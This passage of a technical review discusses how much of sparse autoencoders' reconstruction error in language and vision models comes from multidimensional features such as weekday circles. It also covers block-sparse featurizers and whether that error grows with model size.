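If Gemma's activations consisted entirely of circles with seven latents, the nonlinear FVU would be 0.06, half of the measured value. More generally, $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is at most 0.25, so if each feature's error stays within its own subspace, the features responsible for the nonlinear error must carry at least about half of the total variance. The error is therefore unlikely to come from a small collection of special concepts such as weekdays and months.

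The constant nonlinear error is harder to interpret. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the allocation model predicts that a dictionary with 64 times as many latents would place eight times as many on a circle and reduce the circle's error by about 98%, which does not match a constant error. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the character-count latents in Haiku had similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes. If tiling generally stops becoming finer in this way, the error from tiling would also stay constant.

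### How much error one manifold could cause

A simpler bound applies to any single manifold. If a manifold is present on a share $p$ of tokens and accounts for a share $s$ of the variance on those tokens, it accounts for about $ps$ of the total variance, assuming that activations vary about as much on those tokens as elsewhere. A dictionary that reconstructs the manifold badly loses at most this share, unless its reconstruction is worse than leaving the manifold out.

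Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 0.1% and $s$ is 10% for a weekday circle. The circle then holds 0.01% of the total variance, so missing it completely would raise the FVU by 0.0001. Tiling it with seven latents would raise the FVU by less than a tenth of that. The table keeps $s$ at 10% and varies how common the circle is.

| Error as a share of total variance | On 0.1% of tokens | On 10% of tokens | On every token |
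|---|---|---|---|
| No latents | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| Seven latents, one active | 0.0006% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Spanned exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only a very common manifold could make a visible difference on its own. One that represents position within a line, for example, might be common enough, since that position has a value at almost every token, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report what share of the total variance their character-count curve accounts for.

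Many rare manifolds could still together account for the 6.4% of variance that remains as linear error in the fit for unlimited dictionary size. About 640 completely missing circles of the first kind would be enough, but it would be surprising for a large dictionary to miss so many features this common. With 1 million latents and 60 active at a time, the average latent is active on 0.006% of tokens, so each of these circles would be about 17 times as common. Missing manifolds would more plausibly be much rarer, and the dictionary would then have to miss many more of them to account for the same variance.

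None of these studies directly measures how much of a language model's unexplained variance comes from manifolds. Zaher and colleagues related error to the curvature of whole layers, not of single manifolds. Researchers could measure it directly by taking known manifolds, such as those for ages and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, and calculating how much of the SAE's error on ordinary text lies in each manifold's subspace. They would have to separate this from the error of other features that overlap with the same subspace, and they could only study manifolds they already knew about. Training dictionaries of small subspaces would not require a list of known manifolds, and any drop in error at the same sparsity would give an indirect estimate.

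## Dictionaries made of subspaces, and how much error they remove

If a dictionary makes errors because each entry is a single direction, replacing the directions with small subspaces should reduce the error. A single plane contains every point of the weekday circle, so a dictionary of planes would not need many entries to cover it. *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar, 2010) found that learning a dictionary of subspaces lowers the error on data that are sums of points from a few subspaces.

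Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire call their version a block-sparse featurizer. Each entry, or block, is a group of directions, and only a few blocks are active on one input. Whether a block dictionary has less error than an SAE that uses the same resources depends on how those resources are measured.

### What counts as equal cost

Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents, and a block dictionary has the same number of directions arranged in 8,192 blocks of four. The table compares three ways of using them. Its last row gives the number of bits needed to record which entries are active, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible selections.

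| | 16 latents | 64 latents | 16 blocks of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active entries | 16 | 16 × 4 = 64 | 16 |
| Active numbers | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| Bits to record the selection | 196 | 664 | 164 |

With 16 active entries each, the block dictionary describes an activation with four times as many numbers as the SAE, so a lower error is unsurprising. The SAE has the advantage when both use 64 active numbers, because it can use any 64 directions, including the ones in the 16 best blocks. If its values can be negative and its encoder is perfect, its error can't be higher than that of a block dictionary with the same directions.

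A block dictionary could still have lower error in practice, because choosing 16 blocks may be easier for an encoder than choosing 64 latents. Allowing negative values could also help, since an ordinary SAE needs two latents to cover both ends of an axis. Neither explanation requires the model's features to be multidimensional.

Description length is a fairer measure because it counts the bits needed to specify which dictionary elements are active, as well as the bits for their coefficients. But grouping features can shorten the description even without manifolds, because one-dimensional features that often occur together, such as those for ovens and sugar, also take fewer bits to record as a group.

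### How block-sparse featurizers work

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write the reconstruction as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where $S$ is the set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ numbers. The length of this list, $\|z_g\|_2$, is the concept's intensity, and its direction gives the position within the concept.

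They tested three versions. The vanilla version computes the numbers with a separate encoder and keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest lengths. The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and reuses them as the encoder, with one learned scaling factor. The group-lasso version penalises the sum of the blocks' lengths instead of fixing how many are active, and shrinks each block by a learned threshold $\theta$:

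$$z_g \rightarrow \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|z_g\|_2},\, 0\right) z_g$$

For example, a block with the numbers (3, 4) has length 5. A threshold of 1 changes the numbers to (2.4, 3.2), which reduces the length to 4 but preserves the angle. A threshold of 5 or more sets both numbers to zero.

None of the versions applies a ReLU to the individual numbers in a block. With two perpendicular directions, a ReLU would limit the block to a quarter of the plane, so it could not represent a whole circle. Selection depends only on length, so every point on the circle counts equally toward sparsity. This removes the incentive an L1 penalty creates to tile the circle.

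### Recovering synthetic manifolds

Fel and colleagues' benchmark has 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half are line segments and half are curved shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. Each input is the sum of four features. The dimensions of the features' subspaces add up to nearly twice the dimension of the space, so this benchmark includes superposition, unlike the one Bhalla and colleagues used.

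To score a block dictionary, Fel and colleagues found the block whose activity best predicted each feature's presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that block alone reconstructed. For the SAE, they used Bhalla and colleagues' restricted $R^2$, with as many latents as the feature's subspace has dimensions. The three block dictionaries averaged an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the SAE.

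The SAE in this test was the vanilla version with $b = 1$, so its values could also be negative. Allowing negative values therefore does not explain the difference. However, these scores measure fragmentation, not total error.

Fel and colleagues also tested two recent methods that use multidimensional entries. SMixAE, which combines many small autoencoders, scored 0.71. Its score rose to 0.85 when they allowed negative values and selected whole blocks for each input, but they made both changes at once, so the effect of allowing negative values is unclear. MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, scored 0.38. It assumes that each activation comes from one region, so it cannot represent several features added together. Its score rose to 0.88 when they reused its subspaces in a sum.

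*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026), a follow-up by another team, found that blocks help less consistently. On a similar benchmark, the Grassmannian dictionary scored 0.77, and an SAE with the same number of parameters and active numbers scored 0.36. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to as much as 0.65. When certain features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE scored at most 0.59, while the Grassmannian dictionary still scored 0.77.

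Some features were split between two blocks even though the settings were matched to the data. Increasing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 did not prevent this, and when the number of active blocks was raised from four to eight, every feature was split. The two blocks usually represented nearly perpendicular parts of the feature, so the splitting is closer to a divided basis than to tiling.

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a selection rule that skips a block if it overlaps too much with a stronger one. The share of well-recovered features rose from 77% to 90%. They also observed the opposite problem, in which a three-dimensional block represented up to three separate line segments.

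### Error and description length in image models

Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on real activations from DINOv3, an image model that learns without labels. The dictionaries had 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, of which 8 to 64 were active, and each block had 1 to 32 dimensions.

A first experiment coarsened the activations to estimate how much error the model's tasks can tolerate. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until about 20% of the variance was removed, but depth estimation lost 5% of its accuracy when about 10% was removed.

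Reconstruction improved with block size at every dictionary width and number of active blocks. This comparison holds the number of active blocks constant, so larger blocks also mean more active coefficients. The improvement over single directions shrank as dictionaries got wider. Fel and colleagues explain that a wide dictionary can already cover a feature with several small entries, which suggests that adding latents to the SAE would also remove some of the error that blocks remove.

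They therefore also compared description lengths, using

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \frac{L(D)}{N}$$

for a dictionary of $G$ blocks with $k$ active. The terms are the bits needed for the selection, the active numbers, the remaining error down to a permitted level, and the dictionary itself, whose cost is shared among $N$ tokens.

With 20% error permitted, the Grassmannian version gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. These were shorter than the descriptions with single directions at every width $G$ and number of active blocks $k$. Each comparison keeps $G$ and $k$ fixed, so recording which blocks are active takes the same number of bits in both cases. The larger blocks give shorter descriptions because their extra numbers save more bits on the remaining error than they add. The curves do not directly compare 16 blocks of four dimensions with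 64 single latents, where the blocks would have an advantage because selecting them takes fewer bits.

The result also depends on the version. For the vanilla version, which is closest to an ordinary SAE, the best block size was one, two or three, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues trust the general direction of the effect more than any particular block size, because the differences near the minimum are small and they tested only a few sizes.

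They also trained a dictionary on Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text. Setting one block to different values during generation produced different kinds of pretzel, and varying the values of other blocks changed the shape of a hat or the milk pattern in a cup of coffee. This is evidence that the position within a block affects the output. The experiment did not measure reconstruction error or description length, so it cannot show how much error blocks remove.

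### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. Each neuron covers part of the circle of possible orientations, with gaps between them. SAE latents fill most of the gaps, but each latent still covers only a narrow range.

Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional Grassmannian block that is active at every curve orientation. They rotated synthetic curves through a full circle and recorded the block's contribution to the reconstruction, which traced a closed loop. They then separated the loop into Fourier harmonics. The first harmonic goes around once per full rotation of the curve, the second twice, and so on.

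The second harmonic does not change when a curve rotates by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is why some curve-detecting neurons repeat their response every 180 degrees instead of every 360.

Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so the researchers needed to check that the higher ones came from the network. They kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with noise of the same total size, and passed the result through the same block.

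| Share of variation by harmonic (%) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Block's contribution with noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The higher harmonics almost vanished. The block is active at every orientation, so its output is a linear function of its input and it cannot create harmonics itself. This is good evidence that the harmonics come from InceptionV1. They may help distinguish nearby orientations, as the ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve do for nearby counts, but Fel and colleagues did not test this.

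The block makes the structure much easier to study because a researcher no longer has to find and combine the latents that cover the circle. But the block uses 16 active numbers, and the experiment does not compare its error with that of 16 SAE latents. The case is therefore strong evidence about fragmentation but little evidence about unexplained variance.

### How many dimensions a block uses

A block may leave some of its dimensions almost unused. Fel and colleagues measured this with stable rank, which compares a block's total variance with the variance along its strongest direction:

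$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the block's numbers along its $j$-th principal axis. The stable rank is 1 if all the variance lies along a line, and $b$ if it is spread evenly over $b$ dimensions.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun found that 32,000 concepts in DINOv3 had an average of between two and four dimensions, even when the blocks had 16. They conclude that most concepts in vision models appear to be multidimensional.

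Stable rank can greatly understate how many dimensions a feature occupies, because weaker directions add little to it. For example, if the variance of each harmonic is divided evenly between its two dimensions, the InceptionV1 block has a stable rank of about 3.4 (or 2.3 if the formula is applied to the covariance matrix). But its first three harmonics, which account for 89% of the variance, occupy six dimensions.

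Another measure, effective rank, gives more weight to the weaker directions. For 16-dimensional DINOv3 blocks, Fel and colleagues' figures imply an effective rank of about 10 in the vanilla and Grassmannian dictionaries, but less than 3 in the group-lasso one. The estimate of two to four dimensions therefore depends on both the measure and the type of dictionary.

A high stable rank also does not show that a feature is irreducible. A block containing three unrelated directions of equal strength has a stable rank of 3. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that merged unrelated features in data where they knew the true features. Merging can be useful during training because two features in the same block use only one active block when both are present.

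Engels and colleagues' separability and mixture indices could help distinguish these cases. For instance, three line segments that rarely occur together would have a high mixture index. Calculating both indices for the DINOv3 blocks would give a better estimate of how many concepts are truly multidimensional.

### How many single directions one subspace needs

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two reasons why an SAE might split a multidimensional feature into many latents. One is geometric. Suppose a feature's values cover at least a patch of a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, and the SAE can use at most $k$ latents for each value. To keep the error vector's length below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the number of latents must be at least

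$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

when $k$ is smaller than $d$. The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the patch.

With one active latent, the exponent is $d - 1$, which matches the earlier tiling formula. Reducing the permitted error tenfold multiplies the bound by 10 for a circle and by 100,000 for a sphere in six dimensions.

The bound stops growing once $k$ reaches $d$, because $d$ directions can then span the whole subspace. The bound assumes that the feature fills part of a sphere. The character-count feature in Haiku is a one-dimensional curve that extends through six dimensions, so the bound for a six-dimensional sphere does not apply to it.

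The other reason for splitting is the L1 penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a dictionary that already has a perpendicular basis for the feature, and assume that the encoder always finds the best possible values. The penalty shrinks each active value by $\lambda$, so a point that uses all $d$ directions has a leftover error of length $\lambda\sqrt{d}$. A latent pointing diagonally between the basis directions can remove some of this error at a lower total penalty. They prove that rotating a spare latent towards that diagonal eventually lowers the loss, so the basis is not the best solution.

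They then argue that repeating this step leads to about $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$ latents. This is less certain for real SAEs, because the analysis uses a single feature with fixed intensity and a perfect encoder, whereas Michaud and colleagues found that trained SAEs seemed to learn a basis when intensity varied. The second explanation does not cover top-k SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, selects whole blocks and adds a penalty that discourages each block from using unnecessary dimensions. They prove that, for one feature and one active block, the best solution puts the entire feature in a single block. The proof does not rule out the splits that Jerpelea and Ananthram observed, which arose with several features and without this penalty.

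### Results for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi tested SASA at layer 7 of GPT-2 small and layer 8 of Mistral 7B. The GPT-2 dictionary had 2,048 blocks of six directions and the Mistral dictionary had 4,096 blocks of eight, with ten blocks active in each. They compared these dictionaries with SAEs that other researchers had trained on twice as many tokens.

| | GPT-2, SAE | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral, SAE | Mistral, SASA |
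|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active numbers | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Variance unexplained (%) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Mean feature absorption (%) | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.0 | 18.3 |

In GPT-2, with equally many active numbers, the block dictionary left slightly more variance unexplained, but it was trained on half as much data. In Mistral, it left less than half as much variance unexplained while using far fewer active numbers.

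The Mistral result is the best evidence from a language model that blocks can reduce error, but it does not isolate the effect of using subspaces. The original SAE, from Engels and colleagues' study, had a square-root penalty, which shrinks active values and can add error. SASA instead selects a fixed number of blocks and allows negative values, so a top-k SAE with signed values might also have done better than the original.

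A more closely controlled comparison on GPT-2 used the same data, number of tokens and training schedule for all dictionaries. SASA left slightly more variance unexplained than a top-k SAE (1.1% versus 0.7%), but it reduced mean feature absorption from 11.4% to 4.6%. The two had almost identical scores on an automated interpretability test. The unexplained-variance totals may hide larger differences in what the dictionaries capture if a single direction dominates the variance.

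A description can be compact without dividing features correctly, as one GPT-2 block shows. Its six directions respond to days, months, years and seasons. Dalili and Mahdavi contrast this with the 35 latents in the three clusters that Engels and colleagues found for days, months and years. But those clusters contained separate circles, so the block may have merged several features. It also takes 14 dimensions to account for 90% of the variance in the time-related activations, more than twice as many as the block has.

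Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly, since features there may depend on time or form hierarchies. They also suggest that DINOv3's concepts may be low-dimensional because images are spatial. If so, there is no reason to expect the same dimensions in text. One could test directly whether blocks suit language by training a signed top-k SAE and a block dictionary on the same language model, with equal numbers of directions and active coefficients, and comparing their errors and description lengths.

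## Do larger models depart further from sparse linear features?

Comparing SAEs with block dictionaries on one language model could show how far that model departs from sparse one-dimensional features, but not whether the departure grows with model size. Growth could mean either that dictionaries leave more variance unexplained in larger models or that manifolds cause a larger share of the unexplained variance.

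The total unexplained variance can rise while the share caused by manifolds falls. Suppose a small model's dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and manifolds cause 5 of those 20 percentage points. If a larger model's dictionary leaves 30% unexplained and manifolds still cause 5 points, the total has risen by half, but the manifolds' share has fallen from 25% to about 17%. There is some evidence about the total but almost none about the share.

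### Subject models in the GPT-4 family

The most direct evidence about the total unexplained variance comes from an experiment that Gao and colleagues published in 2024. They trained top-k SAEs with 32 active latents to reconstruct the activations of increasingly large models, called subject models. The subject models all had the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4, and the activations came from a layer five-sixths of the way through each network.

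Gao and colleagues found that larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse, meaning that error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. They don't give the exponents for this comparison, but their separate formula for GPT-4 gives some idea of how much the exponent matters. With 32 active latents, the part of the error that depends on dictionary size $n$ falls as about $n^{-0.16}$, so halving it takes about 71 times as many latents. If it fell as $n^{-0.20}$, halving it would take 32 times as many.

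This is good evidence that a dictionary of fixed size and sparsity does worse on larger models in this family. But ordinary one-dimensional features could produce the same result. If an activation is the sum of 40 perpendicular features of equal strength, an SAE that can use 32 latents leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained. If a larger model represents 50 such features at once, an SAE with the same limit leaves 36% unexplained, although neither model has any manifolds.

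The worse exponent, 0.16, is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a long list of rare features with $\alpha = 0.16$ or from manifolds of about 12 intrinsic dimensions.

### Public dictionaries for Gemma and Qwen

Newer collections of SAEs cover a wide range of model sizes. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs of the same basic design for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters.

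However, simply comparing the FVU of these dictionaries would not isolate the effect of model size. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses SAEs from all five models and lists the same two dictionary sizes for each, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Larger models generally have longer activation vectors, so a dictionary with the same number of latents is smaller relative to the vector's length.

Sparsity is also only roughly matched. The SAEs come in three bands, with a target L0 of 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150. By Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, an SAE with 262,144 latents has an FVU of 0.40 with 30 active latents and 0.36 with 60, the two ends of the middle band. According to the model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, each SAE comes with a file that records its exact L0, so researchers could choose closer matches.

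The older Gemma 2 models show how the other settings change with model size. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) gives their dimensions, and the last two rows are calculated from those dimensions.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 46 |
| Entries in the activation vector | 2,304 | 3,584 | 4,608 |
| Latents per entry, with 131,072 latents | 57 | 37 | 28 |
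| 60 active latents as a share of entries | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

Relative dictionary size has a modest effect, but one large enough to matter. The 9B model would need about 25,500 latents to have as many per vector entry as the 2B model has with 16,384. In the fit for layer 20 of the 9B model, this increase lowers the FVU from 0.311 to 0.295. Latents per entry may also not be the right quantity to match, because a model with vectors twice as long might have room for far more than twice as many nearly perpendicular features.

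Giving larger models larger dictionaries may also leave each latent with less training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists the training data for the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries as 4 billion tokens for 16,000 latents and 16 billion for 1 million. That is about 244,000 tokens per latent in the smaller dictionary and 15,000 in the larger. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to finish training on GPT-4 grows as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. At that rate, 64 times as many latents need about 15 times as many tokens. The larger Gemma dictionary had only four times as many, so some of its error could be due to incomplete training.

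The choice of layer also matters. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of the 2B and 9B models but only for layers 10, 22 and 34 of the 27B model. A fair comparison could use layer 12 of the 2B model, layer 20 of the 9B and layer 22 of the 27B, all about halfway through their networks.

Engels and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of active latents, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, both at layer 12 of the 2B model and at layer 20 of the 9B model. This similar response to dictionary size is weak evidence that the two models behave alike, but it does not show that they have the same amount of nonlinear error.

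Equally good reconstructions could give different FVUs, because the dominant direction from massive activations holds 78% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B but 70% in Gemma 2 9B. Suppose an SAE reconstructs that direction perfectly and leaves 20% of the remaining variance unexplained in both models. The total FVU is then 4.4% for the 2B model and 6% for the 9B model, so the larger model wrongly appears harder to reconstruct.

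Alibaba Cloud's Qwen-Scope collection has 14 sets of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Its developers trained the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens, an eighth of the smallest Gemma 2 budget above, so comparing FVUs between the two collections would be misleading. Comparisons within Qwen-Scope are also difficult because it includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The size of such a model can mean either its total parameters or only the active ones.

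### Circles from language statistics

Theories of why circles form might predict how manifolds change with model size, even without a direct measurement. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace circles to how often words appear near each other. They assume that the probability of two months appearing together depends only on how common each month is and how far apart they are in the year:

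$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(\text{dist}(i,j))$$

Here $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the individual months, and $C$ is a function of the distance between the two months. January then has the same relation to February as July has to August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

They prove what follows for word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from these co-occurrence statistics. Such a model learns the strongest patterns in the table of co-occurrences. When the table has translation symmetry, those patterns are waves around the year. The wave that completes one cycle per year gives each month a position on a circle, and faster waves add ripples. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance, the amplitude of the wave with $n$ cycles per year is approximately

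$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls. Faster waves are therefore weaker.

In this theory, a longer embedding vector lets the model keep more of the weaker, faster waves. The circle remains, but the feature takes up more dimensions, up to 11 for twelve months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports the strengths of two waves in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The two directions of the yearly wave had strengths of 2.17 and 1.59, and those of the twice-yearly wave had strengths of 0.88 and 0.76. A dictionary that captured only the yearly wave would miss 30% of the variance in these four directions.

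This result can't safely be applied directly to large language models. The number of embedding dimensions is only one part of model size, and although Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in language models, their proofs do not cover those models. The exact formulas also assume that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole co-occurrence table. The safer inference is that the symmetry is a property of the text, so training on the same text favors circles in models of different sizes.

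Another of their experiments supports this. They removed every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the time of year. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the edited statistics exactly, including the missing month pairs. Having fewer dimensions than words therefore helps preserve the circle in this case.

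### Circles from limited space

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach a different conclusion about what happens as the number of dimensions grows. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained an autoencoder to compress this list into a shorter vector and reconstruct the list from that vector. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this network has fewer dimensions than features, so it has to store the words in superposition.

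When two words often appear together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, some overlap between their directions helps the autoencoder reconstruct both. In these autoencoders, the directions for the months formed a circle that matched the months' pattern of co-occurrence.

The circle disappeared as the compressed vector got longer. In a simplified version with twelve cyclically correlated features, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. In the Wikipedia version, the months lost their order sooner than the first ten Roman numerals did, so the size at which the change happens varies by concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that small networks tend to keep correlated features perpendicular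 and merge them only when they run out of dimensions.

If this happened in language models, larger models could be closer to sparse one-dimensional features. If the twelve months had perpendicular directions, they would form a mixture instead of an irreducible feature, and an SAE could reconstruct each month with a single latent.

However, it is unknown whether larger language models have more room per feature. Their activation vectors are longer, but they probably also represent more features. Prieto and colleagues also found that clusters of related words weakened in a longer vector, but that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, brought them back. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, so related features might still overlap even when there is room to separate them.

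The two theories differ because they describe networks with different training objectives. A word embedding has to reproduce the statistical relationship between January and February, so their vectors stay similar however many dimensions they have. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder only has to restore each word, which it can do best when the words have perpendicular directions. A language model is trained to predict text, and treating January and February similarly often helps with that, so it may be closer to the word embedding. Measuring the similarity between neighbouring months in models of several sizes could test this guess.

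Prieto and colleagues think a network may represent a quantity along a curve or surface because it needs the quantity for a calculation, not only because space is limited. They trained a network to state the relative position of pairs of US cities, such as whether one is north-west of another. No two cities were correlated in the data, but the network learned a map. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the map coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those coordinates.

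Extra dimensions would not remove the need for a manifold that a model uses in its calculations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve may be one of these, since the model uses it to decide where to break lines. If so, larger models might lose some manifolds that reflect correlations but keep those they calculate with.

### Distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distances on a manifold mean. They assume that each value of a concept has its own direction, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity between directions is a decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance between the values. They then prove that

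$$L_{\text{curve}} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L_{\text{concept}}$$

The length of a path along the curve is therefore proportional to the distance it covers in the concept. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, this relationship did not hold with ordinary calendar distance, because recent years were too far apart on the curve. It held well with a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, where path length and distance in the concept had a correlation of 0.99.

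The equation has no term for model size, and Modell and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes. The equation determines the length of the curve but not how many dimensions it bends through, so a small and a large model could satisfy it equally well with very differently shaped curves.

They explain that curves bend because later layers can easily read out linear functions of an activation, and bending through more dimensions makes more functions of the value available this way. An arc in two dimensions is enough if later layers use only the value itself, while a curve through $p+2$ dimensions can provide every polynomial of the value up to degree $p$ (12 dimensions for degree 10). If larger models calculate more functions of a quantity such as age, they might therefore bend its curve through more dimensions. This could increase the error from manifolds, since Zaher and colleagues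 found that more curved synthetic manifolds left more error in large dictionaries. There is no direct evidence yet that larger models bend curves through more dimensions.

### A study that could separate the causes

The existing experiments on circular features cannot isolate the effect of model size because they compare models from different families. Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday pattern in GPT-2 XL differed from those in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but these models differ in architecture and training data as well as size.

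A better study would use one model family, such as Gemma 3, and train the same kind of SAE on the same text at every model size. It would take activations from several matching depths and measure the error separately from any dominant direction. For each model, the researchers would train dictionaries of several sizes, each until its error stopped falling, to estimate both the error at a given dictionary size and the floor it approaches as dictionaries grow.

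Comparisons between models of different sizes would need to match sparsity in two ways, once with the same number of active latents and once with the same number relative to the dimension of the activation vector. Neither is obviously fairer. A trend that appeared under both would be much more convincing than one that depended on the choice.

Researchers could look for manifolds by training block-sparse featurizers with the same settings at each model size and using the separability and mixture indices to reject blocks that merge unrelated features. The study should report the proportion of features that are irreducible and how much variance they carry, as well as their number, because a larger model may have more features of every kind. Adding artificial circles to the activations would show whether the method detects manifolds equally well at every size.

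The remaining step is to calculate how much of the SAE's error these manifolds cause. On each token, let $A$ be the set of irreducible features present, and let $P_A$ project the error $e$ onto the subspace that they span together. The share of the error in that subspace is

$$s = \frac{E\,\|P_A e\|^2}{E\,\|e\|^2}$$

Part of any error falls inside the subspace by chance. Ten planes would span 20 dimensions, which would contain about 0.9% of a random error vector in Gemma 2 2B and 0.4% in Gemma 2 27B. The researchers would therefore have to compare $s$ with the share of the error in a subspace of the same dimension spanned by one-dimensional features on the same token. The excess would estimate the contribution of the manifolds they had found, and they could track it from the smallest model to the largest.

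None of the experiments on Gemma, Llama, GPT-4 or Claude discussed above has this design, and it is unclear whether anyone has carried out such a study. It is reasonable to expect manifolds in much larger models, since they appear in several open models and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. But there is no sound way to extrapolate how much error they cause from results on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In a model a hundred times the size, that error could be a larger or smaller share of the variance.
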